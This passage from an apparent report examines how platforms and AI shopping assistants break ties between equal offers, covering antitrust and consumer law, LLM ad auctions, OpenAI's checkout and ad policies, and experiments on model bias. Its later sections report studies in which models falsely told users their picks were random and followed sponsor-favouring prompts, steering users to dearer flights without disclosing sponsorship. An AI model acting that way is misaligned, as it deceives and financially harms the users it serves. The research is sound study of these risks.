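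Google had 60 days to comply, and PPC Land puts the deadline at 21 September 2026. On the day of the decision, the European Commission said that Google had begun testing changes to its free shopping, hotel and flight results and that these were "substantial progress towards compliance". It was still assessing changes to shopping ads and sports results. However, the CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), from groups representing rail, airline and hospitality businesses that depend on Google, said that how compliance would work in practice remained unresolved.

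In July, Google was considering an appeal against the fine. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026), published in late September, reports a different appeal, against orders to share search data and open up the Android phone system.

#### AI answers in search

The decision does not cover AI Overviews (the summaries a language model writes above Google's search results) or AI Mode (which answers in a conversation). The European Commission noted in July that Google had proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, and said talks would continue.

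It is unclear whether an AI answer is a distinct service that Google favours over other websites. The Commission's approach to sports results could be relevant, because a summary built mainly from licensed data might not count as search engine output. PPC Land also mentions a Frankfurt court that interpreted the concept of a separate product narrowly in a case about AI Overviews, while acknowledging that the question was unresolved.

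Favouritism within an answer may fit the existing test more easily. Suppose a user asks AI Mode where to compare flights and it names only Google's own service. That service is distinct from search, others offer something similar, and naming only one gives it prominence. A regulator would have more trouble proving this favouritism, because a model's answer can change with the wording of the question or from one attempt to the next, while a box with pictures looks the same to everyone who searches for a product.

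### Amazon's Buy Box

Amazon often faces the earbuds problem, because several sellers can offer the same item on one product page. Amazon chooses one of them for the *Buy Box*, the panel with the buttons for buying the item, and puts the other offers behind a link. Amazon is often one of the sellers. It also charges other sellers for storing and delivering their goods, so it can gain from their sales too.

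The European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's rules for choosing which seller's offer to feature unduly favoured its own retail business and the sellers that used its delivery service. Use of that service is a proxy criterion. It probably predicts fast and reliable delivery, which buyers want, but it also identifies the sellers that pay Amazon for delivery. A ranking could avoid this problem by scoring each seller's delivery record instead. A seller that shipped from its own warehouse would then score the same as one that used Amazon's service, if their records were equally good.

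In December 2022 Amazon settled the case by making commitments that are legally binding in the EU, without a finding that it had broken the law. It promised to treat all sellers equally when it ranks offers for the Buy Box, and to show a second offer alongside the winner if the two differ enough in price, delivery or both. An independent trustee monitors compliance. The Buy Box commitments exclude Italy, whose competition authority had already fined Amazon €1.13 billion over related conduct and imposed its own remedies.

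The second offer helps a buyer who would accept slower delivery for a lower price. It does not help when two offers are identical, because Amazon shows both only if they differ enough. Sellers with identical offers have to rely on the promise of equal treatment, which no buyer or seller can check from a single product page. Later work has tested Amazon's rankings statistically, but such tests have to rule out real differences between the offers as the cause of any difference in outcomes.

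In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. Their main complaint about the Buy Box is that Amazon withholds it from sellers that charge less on other websites, which discourages those sellers from cutting prices anywhere. This complaint concerns pricing rather than Amazon favouring itself. They also allege that sellers must in practice buy Amazon's delivery service to qualify for its Prime programme, and that Amazon places its own products above others that it knows to be better, which goes well beyond favouring them when the products are equally good. A judge allowed most of the case to proceed in 2024 and later scheduled the trial for February 2027.

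#### Whether shoppers lost out

Economic studies of Amazon give less support to the idea that favouritism hurts shoppers than the legal cases might suggest. The economists Kwok-Hao Lee and Leon Musolff used Amazon's sales and price data to model how sellers compete for the Buy Box and how shoppers respond, which let them estimate what would happen under a different rule. Their estimates suggest that favouring Amazon's own offers raised consumer welfare, because many shoppers would rather buy from Amazon than from an unfamiliar seller with a similar offer.

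If shoppers prefer Amazon as a seller, many of those offers were not tied. A shopper who trusts Amazon to accept a return has a reason to choose it at the same price, and a neutral rule would ignore that reason. A rule that considers identity can therefore serve users when identity carries information they care about, as the name of a news outlet sometimes does. The result still depends on how the model describes shoppers' preferences, and with any such estimate it is hard to distinguish a preference for Amazon as a seller from the habit of taking the offer the page presents.

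Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay ran a field experiment with a browser extension that hid Amazon's own brands from some of the volunteers who installed it. Those shoppers mostly bought other products that were comparable on the features the researchers could observe. Losing access to Amazon's brands did them some harm because they had fewer products to choose from, but close substitutes were usually available.

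The experiment removed Amazon's brands, so it doesn't measure the effect of ranking them lower. It does suggest that many choices between these brands and their rivals are near-ties. If so, Amazon's ranking would matter little to shoppers but could matter a lot to the makers of the competing products. Both studies also measure current effects on shoppers better than what shoppers might lose later if rival sellers gave up.

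### What each rule would catch

None of these rules mentions tie-breaks. The table shows how they would apply to an exact tie in which the user loses nothing, first when the platform favours its own option and then when it favours a third party that pays. The last column shows whether a platform without market power would have to comply.

| Rule | Own option favoured | Paying third party favoured | Platform without market power |
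|---|---|---|---|
| US airline rules, 1984–2004 | Banned | Banned | Covered |
| US airline rule since 2016 | Allowed with a notice | Allowed with a notice | Covered |
| EU airline code | Banned | Banned | Covered |
| EU competition law after Google Shopping | Illegal only if it could harm competition | Not decided in that case | Not covered |
| Digital Markets Act | Banned | Unclear | Not covered |
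| Amazon's EU commitments | Banned | Banned for sellers that pay for Amazon's delivery | Amazon only |

The two airline bans apply to favouritism that only breaks ties, because they regulate which factors a ranking can use. A system that used ownership only to order flights with the same fare would still be using a factor related to the airline's identity, even if no passenger paid more. The bans also apply to favouring airlines that pay, because a payment is a fact about the airline and gives the passenger no information about the flight.

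The Digital Markets Act is less clear about payments. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2024), which opened the Google investigation, quotes a passage from the Act's preamble about products that a gatekeeper offers directly or through a business it controls. That description does not cover products from an independent shop that pays the gatekeeper a commission. The requirement that ranking conditions be fair and non-discriminatory might still apply, but the July 2026 decision did not need to settle this because it concerned Google's own services. A gatekeeper could also argue that it treats shops equally if any of them may pay for the same advantage.

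A larger gap is that some rules apply only to companies with market power. A new company's shopping assistant could sell every choice between equally good products to the highest bidder without coming under the Digital Markets Act or the EU's rules on dominant companies. The airline rules have no such threshold. US regulators adopted theirs because a few booking systems were powerful, but the text covered any system that served travel agents and charged airlines a fee. The current US rule covers even a small ticket agent's website if it combines several airlines' flights.

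That rule might apply to an assistant that shows its user a list of flights, if the company behind it counts as a ticket agent. The assistant would then have to put a notice above the list whenever an airline's identity affected the order. But the rule covers only displays that include more than one airline. An assistant that compares flights out of the user's sight and presents a single ticket for approval may have no such display, in which case the rule would not require a notice.

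## Paying to influence what an AI recommends

Travellers who see a notice above a list of flights know that payment may have changed the order. An AI assistant's users can see different things depending on what the payment buys.

The most visible arrangement is a labelled advertisement outside the answer. A user asks about earbuds, the assistant replies, and a card marked "sponsored" appears underneath with an offer from Shop A. Shop A pays for the card, but the payment doesn't change the answer. A sponsored item inside the answer is a little harder to correct for. If the assistant lists three shops and marks one as sponsored, the user can discount that shop but can't see which one it replaced.

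An auction can also shape the text itself, so that payment makes some words more likely than others. No single phrase is then the advertisement, so a label can only cover the whole passage. A commission that matters only when options are equally good is the least visible arrangement. It changes nothing in most answers, and when it decides an exact tie, the advice is just as good. The assistant recommends the chosen shop in the same words it would have used without any payment.

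### Bidding on the next token

In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) propose an auction that runs every time a model writes a token. They designed it for space set aside for commercial content, such as part of a chatbot's screen, not for the assistant's ordinary answers. They start from the idea that a language model can merge two advertisements into one, for example by suggesting a flight with one company and a stay at another's resort.

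Each advertiser supplies a language model that writes the text it would like, along with a single bid. The auction then repeats three steps:

1. Each advertiser's model computes its probabilities for the next token.
2. The auction averages these probabilities, giving more weight to higher bids.
3. The software draws a token from the average and adds it to the text.

If advertiser i bids bᵢ and its model gives token t the probability pᵢ(t), the combined probability is

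q(t) = Σ bᵢpᵢ(t) / Σ bᵢ

Suppose the text so far is "You can buy them from" and the next token will be the name of one of two shops. Shop A's model gives "Shop A" a probability of 0.9, and Shop B's model gives it 0.2. If Shop B bids 1 and Shop A bids nothing, "Shop A" has a probability of 0.2. It rises to 0.55 if Shop A also bids 1, and to 0.725 if Shop A bids 3. However much Shop A bids, the probability can't exceed the 0.9 given by its own model.

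The payment rule adapts the *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Here, an advertiser pays only when its bid changes the token. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "Shop B" if the number is below that name's probability. A bid of 3 from Shop A lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.275.

- If the number is below 0.275, the text names Shop B despite the bid, and Shop A pays nothing.
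- If it is 0.8 or more, the text would have named Shop A anyway, and Shop A again pays nothing.
- If it falls in between, the bid changed the name, and Shop A pays the smallest bid that would have done so. For a draw of 0.45, that is 1.

Averaged over all draws, Shop A pays about 0.45 for this token, although it bid 3.

Dütting and colleagues tested the method on a version of Google's Bard model, using invented brands. When an airline and a resort both wanted to advertise Hawaii, the text mentioned only the airline if the airline's share of the total bids was 100%, both if it was between 40% and 75%, and only the resort if it was 25%. With two competing hotels, the text switched from one to the other when their bids were roughly equal. Near that point, it sometimes mixed up their names and advertised a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", neither of which was bidding.

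Some of the sample advertisements also offered 20% off, or a week's stay for $1,000. The prompts contained no prices or discounts, so the model made these up. In a real recommendation, invented offers could mislead a user whichever shop won.

Dütting and colleagues also tested an average that combines the logarithms of the probabilities, but their payment rule doesn't work with it because raising a bid can move the text away from what the bidder wanted. In one of their examples, two advertisers both want a token to have a probability of 0.5, but equal bids push it to 0.56.

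*Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) objects that the auction needs each advertiser's preferences for every token, which takes a lot of communication. It proposes that advertisers bid only on the finished output instead.

The formula doesn't account for how good each shop is for the user. If a deployer used it to write actual recommendations, a high enough bid could not only decide between equally good shops but also make a worse shop the likely choice.

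### Bidding for a place in the prompt

An auction can instead decide what goes into a model's prompt. Many assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds documents relevant to a request and adds them to the prompt. *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) replaces these documents with advertisements. Its *segment auction* picks one advertisement for each segment of the answer (a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text). The model then writes that segment with a mention of the advertiser and a link.

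Advertisers bid per click. The system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, which should be proportional to the chance that the user clicks. An advertiser's chance of winning is its share of the sum of these weighted bids. In one experiment, a user asked for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and four invented companies competed.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance | Chance of winning |
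|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookHaven | 3 | 0.87 | 2.61 | 54% |
| Velora | 3 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 22% |
| MassMart | 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 13% |
| EspressoEdge | 2 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 11% |

If Velora doubled its bid to 6, its chance would rise from 22% to 37%. With a bid of 7.25, it would match BookHaven's chance despite being less than half as relevant. When two advertisers are equally relevant, their chances are proportional to their bids.

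The auction produces these chances by multiplying each advertiser's total by a separate random factor and picking the highest result. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won with the same random factors. Suppose Velora draws a factor of 2 and everyone else draws 1. BookHaven still wins, by 2.61 to 2.16, and pays 2.16 / 0.87 = 2.48 for a click. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that an advertiser can't do better than to bid what a click is worth to it.

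The experiments also showed a conflict between revenue and quality. Running a separate auction for each of three sentences earned more than choosing three advertisements at once and letting the model arrange them. But the second method kept the text slightly closer to what the model would have written without advertisements, with a similarity of 0.715 against about 0.70. In one sample answer, the model recommended a novel and, in the same sentence, compared its complex themes to the problems that users of BrainChips technology tackle. No label separated the recommendation from the paid mention.

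*LERA* (2026) describes this approach as needing little computation because the auction finishes before the model starts writing. Other designs have the model write possible answers first and use those to decide the auction. This takes more computation but lets the auction account for how an advertisement would read.

### An auction only for ties

A deployer could restrict bidding to options it considers equally good. This sounds like the least harmful way to sell influence, because a shop can't pay to be recommended over a clearly better offer.

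Suppose four shops sell the same earbuds on the same terms apart from price. Shop A charges €50.00, Shop B €50.30, Shop C €50.70 and Shop D €51.20. Each shop pays €44 per pair, so a sale is worth €6.00 to Shop A, €6.30 to Shop B, €6.70 to Shop C and €7.20 to Shop D. The assistant finds that all four prices are within its tolerance of the lowest and holds a second-price auction among the shops. Each shop does best by bidding exactly what the sale is worth to it.

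| Tolerance | Shops in the auction | Winner | Deployer receives | User pays above the lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | A | A | €0 | €0 |
| €0.50 | A, B | B | €6.00 | €0.30 |
| €1.00 | A, B, C | C | €6.30 | €0.70 |
| €1.50 | A, B, C, D | D | €6.70 | €1.20 |

With no tolerance, Shop A gets the order whatever it bids, so it has no reason to pay. A tolerance of 50 cents lets a rival compete and raises the deployer's revenue from zero to €6. Each further increase adds another bidder, which can raise the second-highest bid but never lower it.

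A wider tolerance also lets the deployer auction more orders. If 300,000 of a million orders had at least two shops within 50 cents of the lowest price, and each of those orders brought in €6.00, the deployer would earn €1.8 million. If widening the tolerance to €1.00 raised the number of auctioned orders to 600,000 and the average payment to €6.30, the deployer would earn €3.78 million.

The second problem shown in the table is that the most expensive shop in the auction always wins, because a shop that charges more has more to bid with. A coin toss would sometimes pick the cheapest shop, but this auction never does unless it is the only shop in the auction. The result depends on the shops having similar costs. If Shop A paid only €40 per pair, it could outbid the others and still offer the lowest price.

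If two shops tie exactly and have the same costs, the user loses nothing on the order. Both shops bid their whole profit, and the winner pays it to the deployer. Shops that regularly had to pay this would have a reason to raise their prices to cover it.

### OpenAI's Instant Checkout

In September 2025, OpenAI published a ranking policy that raised this issue directly. Its *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced Instant Checkout, which let users in the United States buy products within a conversation. The feature started with Etsy sellers, and OpenAI said that more than a million merchants using Shopify's online shop software would follow.

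Merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said the fee didn't affect prices or ChatGPT's product results, and that "Instant Checkout items are not preferred in product results". In the next sentence, it listed the factors ChatGPT considered when several merchants sold the same product: availability, price, quality, whether a merchant was the primary seller, and "whether Instant Checkout is enabled".

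The two statements are consistent if they describe different steps. ChatGPT first chose which products to show, such as a pair of earbuds, without favoring those available through Instant Checkout. It then ranked the merchants that sold the earbuds, and Instant Checkout was a factor in that ranking. Kahn (2025) drew this distinction in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, which Fortune updated a day later to make the distinction clearer.

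The promise therefore covered the choice between products, while the factor applied to the choice between sellers. Ties are most likely between sellers, because they offer identical goods. A user who read only that the fee didn't influence product results could easily have assumed that it also didn't affect which seller ChatGPT suggested.

When ChatGPT first offered shopping results, earlier in 2025, the order of merchants came mainly from outside data providers. According to Search Engine Land's *How ChatGPT search ranks products and merchants*, ChatGPT didn't reorder merchants by price, shipping or return policy, and the first price a user saw might not be the lowest. The September policy gave OpenAI more control over the order, so it could take into account both price and its own checkout.

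#### Convenience or payment

OpenAI said it considered all these factors "to optimize the user experience", which is a reasonable defence. With Instant Checkout, a subscriber could pay in a few taps with the card already on file. On another shop's website, the same person might have to create an account and type in an address. If two shops offer the same earbuds at the same price, the one with the quicker checkout is better for most users, so the offers aren't equally good.

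Every merchant with Instant Checkout also paid OpenAI, so ranking by checkout sorted merchants by whether they paid. This makes it a proxy criterion, like the use of Amazon's delivery service in the Buy Box. It is also a rough measure of convenience. A shop whose own website let customers pay just as quickly would get no credit for it, and the ranking would favor Instant Checkout even for a user who preferred the shop's website, perhaps to collect loyalty points.

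Merchants could join fairly easily. OpenAI released the underlying technical standard for anyone to use, and said that a merchant already using the payment company Stripe might need only one line of code. This weakens the complaint that the policy shut sellers out, but shops still have to pay for the advantage.

How much the factor helped OpenAI depends on its weight, which the announcement didn't give. If users value a quick checkout at 50 cents, a ranking that treats it as worth that amount serves them well. A ranking that treats it as worth €3 would put a shop that pays OpenAI above a shop that is €2 cheaper. Even with the right weight, OpenAI would earn more fees than under a ranking that ignored checkout. It is unclear from the wording alone whether the fee influenced OpenAI's decision to include the factor.

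#### What happened to the feature

OpenAI withdrew the original Instant Checkout in March 2026. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, which drew on reporting by The Information, reported that purchases would move to merchants' own apps inside ChatGPT or back to their websites. The Information counted only a dozen Shopify merchants using the feature. Shopify had told Forrester a month earlier that the number was closer to 30, out of millions of merchants on its service.

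On 24 March OpenAI said that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility" it wanted, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that retailers also disagreed about who should control the checkout. Shopify merchants now appear in ChatGPT without extra work. According to OpenAI's *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT*, customers complete the purchase in the merchant's own online store, which opens inside the app.

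So few Shopify merchants took part that the ranking factor probably decided few orders. Etsy had many more sellers, but many offer handmade or vintage items that nobody else sells, so ChatGPT would often have had only one merchant to rank. The case matters more as an example of how a company can describe its policy accurately and still allow payment to influence ties.

OpenAI's more recent description doesn't mention Instant Checkout. Its help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* gives four examples of factors it considers when ranking merchants: price, quality, availability, and whether the merchant makes the product or is its main seller. A copy of *Using shopping research in ChatGPT* from August 2026 has the same wording. These are only examples, so other factors could also count, and neither page explains what happens when two merchants are equal on all four. OpenAI also expects the ranking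 to change, for example by adapting to each user's preferences.

The same question could arise with ChatGPT Wallet, which doesn't yet earn OpenAI a commission. *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026) cites a CNBC report that purchases through Wallet could eventually earn OpenAI money. As Steele notes, some retailers ban AI agents from their sites. An agent therefore has a good reason to prefer a shop that will accept its order. If OpenAI later charged the shops that accept Wallet, this preference would also favour shops that pay, as it did with Instant Checkout.

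### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI handles advertising separately from shopping results. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test on 9 February for adults in the United States on the free or low-cost Go plan. It promised to label ads as sponsored and keep them visually separate from the answer. It also promised what it calls *answer independence*: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you."

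OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, published on 31 August 2026, reported annualised advertising revenue of $1 billion and tens of thousands of advertisers in more than 40 countries. It also repeated the company's promise about answers.

OpenAI has changed how it chooses ads. In February it said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. By late October, OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), described a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommended a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. In the usual form of such an auction, if two ads are equally relevant and the bids are $5 and $3, the $5 bidder wins and pays about $3. Payment therefore decides between equally relevant ads, but users know that advertisers pay for the space.

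The promise of independence has some technical support. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the system that selects ads runs separately from the one that writes replies. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries, finds possible matches and has a language model nominate candidates. If the model that writes the reply never receives information about advertisers' bids, those bids can't affect its choice of words. Users can't check this themselves, so they have to trust OpenAI's account.

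The promise also covers only ads, and a commission on a sale isn't an ad. Instant Checkout fees could have affected the order of merchants without breaking the promise. This limit matters more for Pro subscribers, who were the first to get Wallet. OpenAI doesn't show them ads, so they can't learn anything from its advertising policy about how an agent chooses a shop.

OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents in September 2026. Users who click on an ad can chat with an agent that a business sponsors. 최 (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers. People don't expect a shop's agent to be neutral, so this is closer to the openly partial assistant on Shop A's website than to a hidden principal. But users who move between a sponsored conversation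 and a similar one with ChatGPT may lose track of which is independent.

### Policies at other companies

Anthropic took the opposite position on advertising in February 2026, when it said that its assistant, Claude, would remain free of ads and that advertisers would not influence Claude's responses. It also ran satirical commercials about ads in chatbots. LexisNexis (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called them "funny" but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI would never run ads in the way they showed. A company without ads could still take commissions on purchases, but letting shops pay to be chosen among equally good options would be hard to reconcile with a promise that advertisers have no influence.

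Google sells ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode and labels them as sponsored. Amazon sells sponsored placements in Rufus, its shopping assistant. Amazon also has a direct interest in which seller gets the order, as it does with the Buy Box. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to help choose the ads and posts they see on its other services. That policy doesn't determine how an assistant would choose between two shops.

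Labels on ads are useful, but if an assistant from any of these companies shows one sponsored product and three ordinary ones, the label doesn't show whether payments also affected the order of the ordinary ones.

### Whether the law requires disclosure

Neither US nor EU consumer law has a special rule for payments that only break ties. Zac and Gal argue that existing consumer law is poorly suited to conversational recommendations in general, because it focuses on false claims, omissions and recognisable advertising, while an assistant can influence people through which products it mentions and how it describes them.

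#### European Union

EU law comes closer to a clear answer. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, even if no one can show that they changed a consumer's decision. Since May 2022 the list has included providing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertising or "payment specifically for achieving higher ranking". The list makes no exception for small effects. If a commission moves Shop A above an equally good Shop B in a list of results, Shop A has paid for a higher rank, and the deployer has to disclose the payment.

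The payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission per transaction, according to the preamble to the 2019 directive that added this rule. But the preamble excludes fees for general services, such as listing or membership, unless the parties intend them to bring a higher ranking.

Instant Checkout would have been a difficult case if OpenAI had offered it in the EU. OpenAI could have argued that merchants were paying for a checkout service and ranked higher because that service was convenient. A regulator could have replied that merchants knew from OpenAI's announcement that signing up might improve their ranking. The outcome would probably have depended on what the fee was for, which is hard to establish when one payment covers both the checkout service and a possibly better ranking.

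The directive also requires many companies that let consumers search for products from different sellers to explain the main factors behind the ranking and their relative importance. Search engines are exempt from this duty because a separate law covers them. A company could reasonably argue that a tie-break isn't a main factor when ties are rare, since it applies only after everything else. But when half of all searches end in a tie, the tie-break decides as many results as all the other factors combined.

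Both rules are about ranking and search. They fit fairly well with a chatbot that lists shops, and the directive defines ranking broadly, as the relative prominence of products whatever technology presents them. It is less certain that they cover an agent that compares shops without showing the user the comparison and then buys from one. The directive's general ban on misleading omissions could still apply, but a regulator would then have to show that the missing information was likely to change the average consumer's decision.

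#### United States

US law relies mainly on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces. An omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect their choices. In 2013 FTC staff wrote to remind search engine companies to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones. The FTC's endorsement guides also call for disclosure of a connection between an endorser and a seller when the audience wouldn't expect the connection and it could affect how much weight they give the endorsement.

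An undisclosed payment can be material even in an exact tie, because materiality depends on whether the information would affect the user's choice. Someone who learns that Shop A paid might pick Shop B, or start to doubt that the offers were equal. The deployer's best argument is that the payment made no difference to what the user received, but materiality doesn't require the user to lose money. The separate ban on unfair practices is harder to apply because it requires substantial injury to consumers. Small losses to a large number of people can qualify, which could matter for near-ties, but an exact tie involves no such loss.

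The deployer's position is much weaker if it has promised that payments never affect its recommendations. In 2020 LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle an FTC case. According to the FTC, LendEDU told consumers that payments didn't affect its rankings, while it sold higher positions to lenders. The FTC generally presumes that an express claim is material, so a deployer that made such a promise and then used commissions to break ties would struggle to argue that the false statement didn't matter.

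A deployer that has promised nothing has a better case, and the result may depend on whether knowing about the commission changes what users choose. A regulator could show two groups the same recommendation for one of two equally good shops, tell only one group about the commission, and count how many people in each group pick the other shop. If the numbers were almost the same, the deployer could reasonably argue that it had left out nothing material.

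## What language models do when options are equal or nearly so

An assistant can favour one seller in ties even if no seller has paid for the preference, because the underlying language model has its own tendencies. Researchers have measured these by giving models identical or similar options and counting how often they pick each one.

### The same product under ten names

The clearest test of an exact tie is in *Incumbent Advantage*, by Xi Chu and YuPeng Hou. They showed models ten skincare products with the same active ingredients, size, price, star rating and number of reviews. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe. Chu and Hou invented names for the other nine and checked that the models didn't recognise them. A model with no preference between names would recommend the real brand about 10% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended it in all 670 valid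 trials, in English and in Chinese.

Chu and Hou then gave an invented brand a small advantage. With identical specifications, it had won between 3.6% and 6.0% of the time. With the smallest advantage they tested, it won between 64% and 80% of the time, depending on whether the advantage was in rating, price, reviews or ingredients. They estimated that it would win half the time with 0.075 more stars or a price 7.3% lower. They calculated these thresholds by drawing a straight line between the two results, so the true thresholds could be lower or somewhat higher.

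The models behaved as if they had a sizeable tolerance. If the same threshold applied to €50 earbuds, an unknown brand would have to be €3.65 cheaper to win half the orders. The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. With Claude, it never won half the time at any rating advantage tested, and its highest share was 42.5%.

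In another 14,395 trials, Chu and Hou varied quality, brand and position in the list together. Brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in how the models ranked products, position explained 6.5%, and price, rating and reviews explained 82.4%. Brand explained so little because the trials included many large differences in quality, and good products beat bad ones whatever their names. Among products of medium quality, though, those with a real brand ranked 1.5 on average and those with an invented one 5.6. How often brand decides a sale therefore depends on how often shoppers face close choices.

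Buyers have good reason to care about reputation in skincare, but Chu and Hou found the same pattern when they repeated the test with USB-C cables and AA batteries. An invented brand with identical specifications won only 0.8% of the time.

The design's main weakness is that the rivals were fictional. As with news outlets, a known name may give the user useful information, so the products may not be quite equal. Chu and Hou argue that the models weren't simply penalising unknown names, but their experiment can't show how a model would choose between two real brands.

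#### When every name is familiar

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, tested 102 models in autumn 2026 on 42 kinds of product and service. When asked to name a running shoe brand, the models mostly named Nike. When asked to recommend some and then pick one, they mostly picked Brooks. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories. For example, the models most often picked Firefox over Chrome, DuckDuckGo over Google, and Aldi over Walmart, although Chrome, Google and Walmart were the brands they named most often.

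These questions gave no prices or specifications, so the options weren't exactly tied, but the models had only names to go on. Together with the skincare results, the answers suggest that models prefer a known name to an unknown one, but choose between known names based on something other than fame. Web access may not change this much. In a spot check, Claude Opus 5.5 could search the web but answered all 42 questions without searching.

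Real options usually differ in several ways at once, so the choice can depend on how a model weighs those differences. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose between real New York hotels that varied in price, star rating and reviews. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Neither was wrong, because the user hadn't said how much a better hotel was worth. After adjustment for price and quality, 11 of the 23 models whose choices depended on the options preferred each of the five big hotel chains to comparable independent hotels. Adjusting for neighbourhood as well reduced that number to seven.

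#### Wording and shortlists

An unknown seller can break a tie by changing its product description. When Chu and Hou added an invented clinical trial or similar authority claim to an unknown brand's description and left the products otherwise identical, that brand won 73% of the time. They estimate that such a claim is worth about 0.17 stars. But these claims work only while they are unusual. The real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20% when one of nine rivals made such claims, but recovered to 94% when all nine did.

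The software that prepares the list can matter more than any of this. In a small test, Chu and Hou added a retrieval step that gave the model only the five products whose descriptions best matched the request. The real brand, which the model had preferred, didn't make the shortlist, so its share of recommendations fell to zero.

### Position in the list

Some models sometimes choose an option because it is listed first. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, showed six models a car that they had recommended earlier alongside an alternative from an online forum. Each pair appeared in both orders, and the models could call it a tie. Llama-8B, a small model, chose the first-listed car both times in 94 of 367 comparisons, or 25.6%. The other models were more stable and kept their original recommendation in 78.5% to 85.8% of comparisons. A model whose choice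 reverses with the order probably has no firm preference between the two cars and is using the order to break the tie.

Weaker models can ignore the differences between options. Five of the 28 models in Kireyev's hotel test took the first option in 88% to 100% of tasks, even when the hotels were very different. All five were small, with at most eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). If a deployer used one of them to save money, whoever set the order of the list would decide most or all of the bookings.

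Larger models still favor options by their position, though less strongly. In *LLMs Play Favorites*, Pinkowish asked four models to choose an AI supplier for an invented company from four proposals, and rotated the order of the proposals. A model unaffected by order would choose each position 25% of the time. Across all runs, including some with real differences between the proposals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first proposal 33% of the time and the last 37%. GPT-5.4 mini chose the last 40% of the time and the second only 12%.

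Telling a model to ignore position helps only a little. In one set of results from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of selection by about 1.9, and by about 1.5 when researchers told the agent to ignore position.

### Asking a model to choose at random

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can act as neutral tie-breakers. A user who couldn't decide between two leisure activities asked the model to pick one at random. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the same models how much they favoured each activity. The GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they rated more highly.

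For GPT-5.5, the correlation between its ratings and its picks was 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Giving the model a clock to use as a source of randomness reduced this to 0.53. The model often read the time before deciding which activity each number would select, so it could choose a rule that gave the one it preferred. A tool that tossed a coin reduced the correlation to 0.14. For a fair draw, ordinary software therefore has to both supply the random number and fix in advance which option each result selects.

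The models mostly told the user that their picks were random, sometimes even when a summary of their reasoning showed that they had chosen an activity on purpose. So a user who asks an assistant to toss a coin between Shop A and Shop B can't rely on its word that it did.

### When the prompt favours a sponsor

In the flight-booking test by Wu and colleagues, the system prompt expressed the deployer's interest by suggesting that the model favour airlines that pay commission. The model saw two flights on similar schedules, with the sponsored one costing nearly twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsored airlines at random in each trial so that a model's preference for particular airlines wouldn't affect the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

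In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Many models mentioned a sponsored alternative anyway, and Wu and colleagues counted how often the models left out that it was sponsored. These are the results for five of the 23 models, averaged over users and reasoning settings.

| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Mentioned a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship |
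|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

The model least willing to recommend the expensive flight was also the least likely to disclose a sponsorship. Refusing to harm the user and disclosing who pays are separate behaviours, and only disclosure protects the user when the options are equally good.

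The models also treated users differently according to their apparent wealth, which they could infer from details such as occupation. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of privileged users and 49% of disadvantaged ones. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude Opus 4.5. This may be because many models give price less weight when the user seems rich. If so, a wealthy user's assistant would in effect tolerate larger price differences, and a sponsor could charge that user more before losing the sale.

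#### What this says about ties

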